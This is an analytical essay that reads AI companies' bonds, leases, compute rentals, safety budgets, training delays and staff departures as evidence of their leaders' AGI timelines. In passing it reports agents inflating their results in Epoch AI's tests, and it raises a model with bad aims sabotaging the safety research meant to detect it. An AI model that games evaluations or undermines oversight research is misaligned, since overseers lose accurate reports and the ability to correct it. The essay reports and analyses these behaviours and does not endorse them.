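Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter of 2026. In February it had also sold 100-year bonds in British pounds. A company that expects AGI soon has good reason to borrow for as long as possible. If AGI brought very rapid growth, interest rates would probably rise, because companies would compete for money to invest and people who expected to be richer would see less need to save. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for 30 years at 5 percent, and two years later AGI pushes rates for similar loans to 10 percent. The company still pays $500 million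 a year while new borrowers pay $1 billion, and its lenders now hold bonds worth only about $5.3 billion.

Long bonds are therefore better evidence of what their buyers expect than of what the borrower expects. An investor who accepts an ordinary interest rate for 30 years probably doesn't expect AGI to transform the economy soon. The borrower may expect AGI, or may want to finance buildings that last for decades.

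A 30-year lease, like Meta's longest, suits a believer for the same reason that Anthropic's 20-year contracts do. At the end of September, Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started. It had also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment, and may have to pay if the tenants can't.

Alphabet's largest commitment was $924.4 billion of future purchases, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is slightly more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion of computing commitments. At third-quarter rates, however, it equals less than two years of Alphabet's revenue, while Anthropic's commitments equal 13 years of its own. Part of Alphabet's commitment also pays for chips that it sells to others. Alphabet is therefore taking much less risk than Anthropic, and needs less confidence in AGI to justify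 it.

### The 2023 argument about Alphabet

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that Alphabet's conduct showed its managers did not expect transformative AI by 2043. They used "transformative AI" to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed on a large scale, which is a much stricter standard than AGI in a laboratory.

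Alphabet's spending at the time was consistent with their claim. In 2022 it spent about $59 billion buying back its own shares, almost twice the roughly $31 billion it put into capital spending. Its managers' statements were less consistent with the claim. In May 2023 Hassabis said that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade.

Alphabet has since reversed its priorities, going from buying its own shares to selling them. Its capital spending reached $91.4 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*, and in 2026 it should be more than six times the 2022 figure. If the earlier restraint was evidence that Alphabet didn't believe its leaders' AGI timelines, the later spending is some evidence that it does.

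The 2023 inference may still have been right about 2023, because the managers could have changed their minds as the technology improved. Its weakness was that 2043 was 20 years away, while a server that Alphabet bought in 2023 would wear out by about 2029. A manager who expected transformative AI in 2040 had no reason to buy servers for it 17 years early, so low spending in 2023 was at most evidence against AGI in the 2020s. The recent spending is also evidence only about the near term. It suggests that Alphabet's managers expect profitable uses for far more computing power by about 2032, but cloud customers could provide those uses without transformative AI.

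The boom also barely changes the paper's forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and got 0.4 percent. They gave one step, a massive expansion in chip and power production, a 46 percent chance. If current spending made that step certain, the total would rise only to 0.9 percent. If the two steps for inventing the necessary software were also certain, it would rise to 3.6 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about robots, regulation, war and the cost of running AGI, which they gave a 16 percent chance of falling below $25 an hour.

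Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI when he wrote the paper. He and Allyn-Feuer gave AGI less than a 1 percent chance of transforming the economy by 2043, but they were optimistic enough about AI to devote their careers to it. Alphabet's managers could likewise build data centers without expecting AGI to transform the economy by then.

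## SpaceX and xAI: early AGI dates and computing power rented to a rival

Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to AI labs as an ordinary line of business, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a more unusual supplier. Musk gives some of the earliest AGI dates of any company leader, and he founded the AI lab xAI in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI. In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, began renting much of the lab's computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals.

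### Musk's dates since 2020

| When | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, New York Times | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed, though AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that month |
| May 2022, Twitter | He would be surprised not to see AGI by then | 2029 | Not yet due |
| April 2024, interview | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
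| April 2024, same interview | AI's total computing exceeds all humans' | 2029 | Not yet due |
| January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |
| July 2026, The Economist | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | 2031 | Not yet due |
| August 2026, X | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | AI surpasses people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Not yet due |
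| November 2026 | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Already | AI had just helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but people still set the priorities in AI research |

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the 2024 and August 2026 forecasts and argues that Musk just moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million each time and got no answer. The date in the July forecast, summarized in Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), has also moved later. In April 2024 Musk thought AI would overtake all of humanity in five years, and more than two years later he still thought it was five years away.

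Musk's latest statements moved the date earlier instead. In September he still expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. By November 22 he was saying it had already arrived, according to Mark (2026) in *Elon Musk*. These dates change too much to plan a data center around, so Musk's spending is a better guide to what he expects.

### How xAI's accounts became SpaceX's

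xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Because Musk controlled all of these companies, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if they had been one business, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The AI figures therefore include X. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes after its June listing, a tighter grip than Zuckerberg has on Meta, so its budget should reflect his expectations fairly directly.

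| AI business | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | $4.00 | $9.40 | $2.20 |

SpaceX's AI segment had $16.44 billion in capital spending in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). That was more than the whole company's revenue for the quarter, including rockets and satellite internet. Meta's capital spending was 54 percent of its revenue. Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028 (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

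The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It had probably stopped losing money by the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, of which $2.37 billion came from the division that runs the Starlink satellite internet service. That leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. Rockets lost money in 2025 and early 2026, and if they still did, AI must have made more than $0.4 billion.

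Staff pay is harder to estimate, but SpaceX's accounts allow a rough upper limit on the stock-based part. The company reports an adjusted result for its AI business, a measure that normally excludes depreciation and stock-based compensation. In the first quarter the adjusted loss was $0.6 billion, about $1.9 billion smaller than the operating loss. Stock-based pay was therefore probably no more than $1.9 billion, or 24 percent of the unit's capital spending, and depreciation on the data centers must account for much of the difference between the two losses.

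In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a startup that makes a programming tool, as The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports. SpaceX acquired a product and its customers as well as a team, so the price can't be compared with Meta's offers to individual researchers. The purchase suggests that Musk had not given up on competing.

### The leases in both companies' filings

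The first deal covered Colossus, xAI's original data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs (the specialized chips that run AI). By June the deal also included part of Colossus II, a newer site nearby, which brought the total to about 325,000 GPUs.

| Filing | Rent per month | Total | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May and June 2026 | $1.25 billion through May 2029, less in the first two months | Nearly $45 billion | 90 days' notice from either side, after the first three months |
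| Anthropic, seen by Reuters in September | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic, October and November | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion, and IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) puts it at up to $84.5 billion. Anthropic repeated the October terms in its November 10 filing, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). The largest total, $120.5 billion, equals about 13 percent of the $900.9 billion of computing commitments that Anthropic reported in that filing.

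The two companies' filings are consistent where they can be compared. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since June. SpaceX's third-quarter report instead lists a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5 percent of revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. That amount is between the June and December rents, as expected while SpaceX is still delivering machines.

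Most of the $120.5 billion is uncertain. If either company gave notice as soon as the contracts allowed, both agreements would end by about the end of June 2027. The rent from December until then would be at most $22 billion, less than a fifth of the total.

Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, for $920 million a month until June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). 董, in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*, adds that the full rent starts in October 2026 and covers about 110,000 GPUs, and that after the end of the year either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal.

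### How much SpaceX rented out

The case against Musk's sincerity depends on how much of its computing power SpaceX rented out. If it had rented out only a tenth of its chips, the leases would hardly matter.

Anthropic's share of the computing power in the summer of 2026 can be estimated from electricity use. The 220,000 GPUs at Colossus draw a little over 300 megawatts. At the same rate, Anthropic's 325,000 would draw about 440 megawatts. SpaceX's prospectus put the two sites' total at about 1.0 gigawatt, while InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) cites a Barron's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the second quarter. By this estimate, Anthropic was renting 32 to 44 percent of the total.

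The share of SpaceX's chips that will be rented out in December can be estimated from rental prices. Anthropic's June rent works out to about $3,800 per GPU per month and Google's to about $8,400, probably because Google is getting newer chips. If Anthropic pays Google's price for all the GPUs it has added since June, it will have about 550,000, and the two companies together will have about 660,000. Musk's target for the end of 2026 was more than a million GPUs at Colossus II, or at least 1.2 million including the original site. On those assumptions, SpaceX has rented out a little over half of its chips. Other assumptions about Anthropic's price give shares from 39 to 75 percent.

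The share of its computing power that SpaceX rents out could fall quickly. The company plans to have 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to the same Barron's report, far more than it rents out now. But SpaceX also said in its prospectus that it expected to sign more leases of this kind.

### Whether a believer would rent to a rival

The leases look strange given SpaceX's own prospectus, which says that leadership in AI will be "defined by the ability to rapidly scale compute capacity". SpaceX is now renting that capacity to a competitor. The prospectus also values the yearly market for business applications of AI at $22.7 trillion and the market for AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion, so SpaceX is earning its rent in what it considers by far the smaller market. In August Musk argued that his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something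 About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not follow his reasoning.

At full rates, Anthropic and Google together will pay SpaceX about $48 billion a year. SpaceX should turn that down if using the chips itself would raise its chance of winning the AGI race enough to outweigh the lost income. The table shows how large that increase must be for invented values of the prize.

| Value of winning to SpaceX | Rise in its chances that would justify keeping the chips for a year |
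|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 4.8 percentage points |
| $5 trillion | 1.0 percentage point |
| $20 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |

The true thresholds are lower, because the same chips also improve Anthropic's chances. So unless Musk urgently needed the rent, renting out half the chips implies that he doubts at least one of three things: that AGI is very close, that the winner will take most of the gain, or that SpaceX could be the winner.

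His remarks to staff suggest that he doubts the third. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. The same story appears in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). That month he also told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. 董 describes departures of key staff and research setbacks at xAI before the listing. Chips are worth less to a lab that lacks the people to use them well. A leader who thinks AGI is a year away and that another company will build it has a strong reason to rent computing power to that company.

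SpaceX said in its prospectus that the lease would "monetize unused compute capacity", and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus II. Many of the chips it left behind were older Nvidia models, H100s and H200s. Idle chips are a good explanation for the first deal but a poor one for the later deals. By August Musk was making some engineers justify their GPU use every week and threatening to fire anyone who wasted GPUs, which suggests that SpaceX had no machines to spare. Yet the rent Anthropic agreed to pay more than doubled between June and October.

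According to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX also gave Anthropic access to some of its newer machines at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5.

The need for cash explains more. SpaceX lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, according to *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (Morningstar, 2026). At that rate, the cash would have run out before the end of the year. The share sale in June was meant to raise $75 billion, less than four quarters of capital spending at the third-quarter pace. The two tenants' full rent would cover about 60 percent of that spending.

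Renting out chips to pay for more chips can make sense even on a short timeline if the company builds fast enough. SpaceX says it brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, while a data center usually takes a year or two. If Musk expects the decisive moment at the end of 2027, he can rent out machines in 2026 and have more ready by then. This reasoning fails if superintelligence has already arrived, as Musk said in November.

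Musk has also given staff a plainer commercial reason. He told them that what matters is how much money each chip earns, not how well a model scores on tests, and that companies whose chips don't pay for themselves may go bankrupt, as Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, reports. Amodei said much the same about bankruptcy, but he was explaining why he had not bought more computing power. Musk kept buying and found tenants. (Faisal also writes that rent brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, but that is the share of the whole AI business, including Grok and X.)

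The notice clause is the argument that best reconciles the rental with an early AGI date. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". A landlord who expects AGI should want a short lease so that he can take the machines back or raise the rent, whereas a skeptical one would try to hold the tenant for as long as possible while prices are high. A tenant who expects AGI should want a long lease at a fixed price, like Anthropic's 20-year contracts.

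But SpaceX also had a regulatory use for the clause. In late May the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX should have filed the Anthropic contracts publicly, as companies must do with contracts they substantially depend on. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as proof that it did not depend on them, and said it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. When SpaceX first had the chance to give notice, around August, it instead leased Anthropic more machines and agreed to a longer fixed period.

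In September, Musk said that SpaceX might lead the field in about six months, according to InternetUA. That would be around the end of March 2027, when both fixed rental periods with Anthropic will have ended or be about to end. He should ask for his chips back at that point if he believes that forecast and believes that AI will surpass people in every field by the end of the year.

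## Safety spending and OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

A company can buy chips or bid for researchers without believing in AGI, because both can help it earn money from ordinary customers. It has much less reason to pay for research on controlling AI that is smarter than people unless its leaders expect such AI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to that research, so outsiders can check whether it kept the promise.

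OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The company believed superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the main technical problems by July 2027.

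### How the pledge shrinks

Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That was true then, but the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and AI companies have been adding computing power very quickly.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge, and its total then tripled every year. OpenAI could have meant that it would set aside 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total, at five a year.

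| Date | OpenAI's total | Share if it sets aside 20 units a year | Share if it sets aside 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If the total only doubled each year, the shares in July 2026 would be 2.5 percent and 0.6 percent. Either way, OpenAI could keep its promise and still devote only a tiny share of its computing power to superintelligence safety in the years when it thought superintelligence was most likely to appear.

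### What the team received

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team, which by then had about 25 people, and moved its members to other jobs. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

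One of these people said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated OpenAI for the New Yorker, and daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes their finding as 1 to 2 percent of computing power.

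That figure exactly matches the slowest of the three schedules and is not far below the five-unit schedule, which would have come to about 2 percent of OpenAI's total by May 2024 if the total was tripling. So it is hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its pledge by then. But a company that intended to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year would have kept the team meant to use it.

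The pledge's four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI promised the computing power for work on the problem, not only for this team. If OpenAI's total computing power has tripled every year, it could meet even the generous version of the pledge, 80 units in all, by using about 3 percent of its computing power for alignment between July 2026 and July 2027.

OpenAI may already be spending that much, depending on what counts. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to computing needs. If OpenAI monitored 15 percent of its computing this way, the monitoring alone would use 3 percent of the total. However, this monitoring is meant to detect misbehavior by OpenAI's current models, and OpenAI said in 2023 that the Superalignment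 team's work would come on top of such efforts.

Chips were scarce, so the refused requests are good evidence that OpenAI's managers valued other projects more. They also suggest that the managers took the risk of extinction less seriously than the announcement implied, or doubted that this team could reduce it. The refusals don't show that the managers expected superintelligence later than 2030, since a manager who expects it early may want every chip for building it.

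### What the companies disclose in 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI labs report how they divide their computing power, and it gives a snapshot of its own. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI took about 12 percent.

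One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety. The figure also looks low compared with Amodei's statement in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI's risks. But he was also counting policy work and public warnings, which need staff but few chips.

Anthropic has since moved more people to safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from the teams that build and run the company's models by the end of November 2026, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. If the total is about 150 people, that is roughly 3 percent of the workforce.

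OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 include any spending on safety research under research and development, without a separate line for it. Tech Brew reports that Altman, in an interview with the New Yorker, distanced himself from much of traditional AI-safety thinking but said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That category is so loose that outsiders could not check the percentage going to safety even if OpenAI published it.

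The accounts of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX have no separate line for safety either. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. These growth rates fit a modest program that expands over time, as one would expect from a leader with a ten-year timeline, but they are little guide to the program's size.

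AI companies also fund safety research outside their own labs. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside work on aligning superintelligence, about 0.1 percent of what it spent on research and development the next year. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience". It did not say at the time how it would divide the money or by when it would spend it. Most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI shares, so its giving doesn't force the company to choose between safety and chips, and is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers would give up for safety.

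Outside assessments cover AI labs' plans and conduct more than their budgets. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and gave none better than a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. In November 2026 a coalition organized by another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Campaigners can be harsh graders, and evaluators with access inside the labs may provide better evidence. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to monitor measures such as the 6 percent.

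### Why the share is hard to measure

A lot of safety work also makes a better product. OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was to train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the same method made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Agents inflated their results in Epoch AI's tests, and an engineer who stopped this would make them safer and much easier to sell. Even filters that block dangerous requests can help the business, because a company may need them before it can release a model at all.

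In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log details of every computing job, such as its type, user and model, so that auditors can separate capabilities work from everything else. They concede that a company trying to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra checks. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total research computing power, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

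The table estimates Anthropic's safety spending under a narrow and a broad definition of safety, to show how much the estimate depends on the definition. Anthropic probably spent about $7.3 billion on computing power for research in the first half of 2026. Only the 6 percent figure comes from Anthropic, and the other percentages are assumptions.

| Cost, first half of 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate |
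|---|---|---|
| Computing for research, $7.3 billion | 6% is safety: $0.44 billion | 20%, including work that also improves the product: $1.46 billion |
| Computing for customers, $2.4 billion | None is safety | 10%, for filters and monitoring: $0.24 billion |
| Staff, 5,300 people at $107,000 a month | 5% work on safety: $0.17 billion | 20% work on safety: $0.68 billion |
| Total | $0.61 billion | $2.38 billion |
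| Share of all operating costs | 4% | 14% |

Both staff figures are somewhat too high, because Anthropic had fewer employees in the spring than in September. The two totals are $1.2 billion and $4.8 billion at an annual rate.

This range is too wide to reveal much about timelines. Suppose a leader thinks Anthropic needs to do $10 billion of safety work before AGI arrives. The company should then spend $5 billion a year if the leader expects AGI in two years, but only $1 billion a year if the leader expects it in ten. The high estimate of Anthropic's spending fits the two-year timeline, and the low estimate fits the ten-year one.

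If the company keeps its definitions the same, changes over time are easier to interpret. Adding 150 people would increase the safety staff by more than half on the low estimate and by about a seventh on the high one. The number is growing on both estimates, as one would expect if Amodei's forecast of rapid progress is sincere.

### Whether the stated beliefs imply a larger budget

Amodei thinks that AGI is dangerous and that developers can make it less so, so low safety spending would be evidence against his sincerity. He estimates a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, but in his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than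 he argues for it, but the inference from spending to sincerity doesn't depend on the quality of his argument.

If AGI is two years away, doubling the low estimate of Anthropic's safety spending would cost another $2.4 billion by then. Anthropic's market value was falling toward $1 trillion in late November (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, shareholders alone would recover the extra spending if it lowered the risk by 0.24 percentage points, from 10 percent, the low end of his range, to 9.76 percent.

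The case for spending more on safety is far stronger when everybody else is counted. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. If that cost $2.4 billion, it would come to $3,000 per life, much less than rich countries pay to save a life through safer roads or new medicines. On Amodei's own numbers, Anthropic should spend more unless the next few billion dollars would barely reduce the risk.

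*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research on better models. If the lab faces a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving chips from customers to safety reduces the chance to 14 percent. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan's finding that the lab should do most of the extra safety work early is more useful for judging a company, because it implies that a leader who expects AGI soon shouldn't put that work off.

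If few people are qualified to do this work, that is a reason to give the existing researchers more computing power. The objection that more money would only bid up their pay was probably truer in 2023 than it is now. Even then, OpenAI was recruiting machine-learning experts with no background in alignment, and its team ran short of chips while it still had people to use them. Anthropic's transfers suggest that engineers who train models can learn to protect them. AI can also do some of the work. Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". The same passage contains a better objection to giving researchers more computing power, which is that a model with bad aims could sabotage the research meant to detect them.

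Another reply is that safety work happens inside ordinary research, so it would not appear in a budget. After the Superalignment team broke up, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. This approach is reasonable if most of the danger comes from more capable versions of today's models, but it is a poor answer to the problem OpenAI described in 2023, that people would be unable to supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

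The companies most often cite competition in their defense. Anthropic wrote alongside its July figures that it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down, which comes close to admitting that competition keeps the safety share below what it would choose. OpenAI once had a policy for this situation, a promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. In 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered that a deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block any merger, according to New Yorker passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed.

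Competition is a better explanation for why a lab would not slow down alone than for why its safety budget is small. In Gan's model, a lab that moves chips from serving customers to safety work reaches each new capability on the same date as before, so it loses sales but does not fall behind its rivals. Doubling the safety share of Anthropic's research computing would have cost about $0.9 billion a year at first-half rates. The company could afford that, since it paid $5 billion for short-term computing power in the third quarter alone. But chips were harder to find than money, and customers were already complaining about usage limits, so the extra safety work would have cost the company more than $0.9 billion a year.

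### What it costs to hold a model back

A company can also give up earnings for safety, which doesn't show up in a budget. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to make the model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its growth. The delay is better evidence than the warning because Anthropic reports it as something that happened. Mowshowitz thinks that, in the prospectus as a whole, Anthropic downplays how much it is willing to give up for safety.

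On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the decision. This delay may overlap with the one the prospectus mentions, so the two shouldn't be added together. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

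As a rough upper limit, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $4 billion in one quarter's revenue, more than the high estimate of what it spent on safety in half a year. Its revenue was growing by about 45 percent a quarter, and another such quarter would bring in $25 billion. If the delay pushed the whole growth curve back by six weeks, that quarter would bring in about $21 billion. The real loss is probably much smaller, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers.

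Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the delay was announced, adding roughly $70 billion to the company's value if it was then worth $1 trillion. Rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. But if investors reward a pause, a leader could announce one without fearing AGI. Anthropic also had political reasons to look careful, because a new Congress was about to take up AI regulation.

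Amodei wants a rule that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei and Altman agreed in September that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), so the difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its rivals are free to continue.

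These delays are better evidence that Amodei believes his warnings than anything in the budget, because Anthropic can't recover the lost time. They are weaker evidence of when he expects AGI, because theft and hacking are already risks with Anthropic's current models, and a leader who expected AGI in ten years would also have reason to guard against them.

### Staff who warn and staff who leave

Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen people for Axios, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. They said that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and are difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.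 Several feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A lab that keeps a model for its own research loses sales but gains a research tool its rivals lack, along with the chips that would have served customers. Leaders who expect the race to AGI to be decided in the next two years might prefer that trade even if they had no safety concerns. Only a limit on internal use, like the one Amodei described, clearly slows the lab down.

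In 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken shares back and would change the terms. Leike, Sutskever and at least six other safety researchers left within a few months. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By August 2024, nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

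Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded largely because they thought OpenAI neglected safety, now faces similar complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before the share sale made many of his colleagues rich. He spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the first day of trading. Anthropic's head of alignment, who stayed at the company, wrote that month that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

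People who resign are usually the most worried, so they are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks and a worse one to what the chief executive expects. Most also leave over trust or the pace of development, which outsiders can't measure. Leike made a more specific complaint in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people who knew its work told Kahn that this was true.
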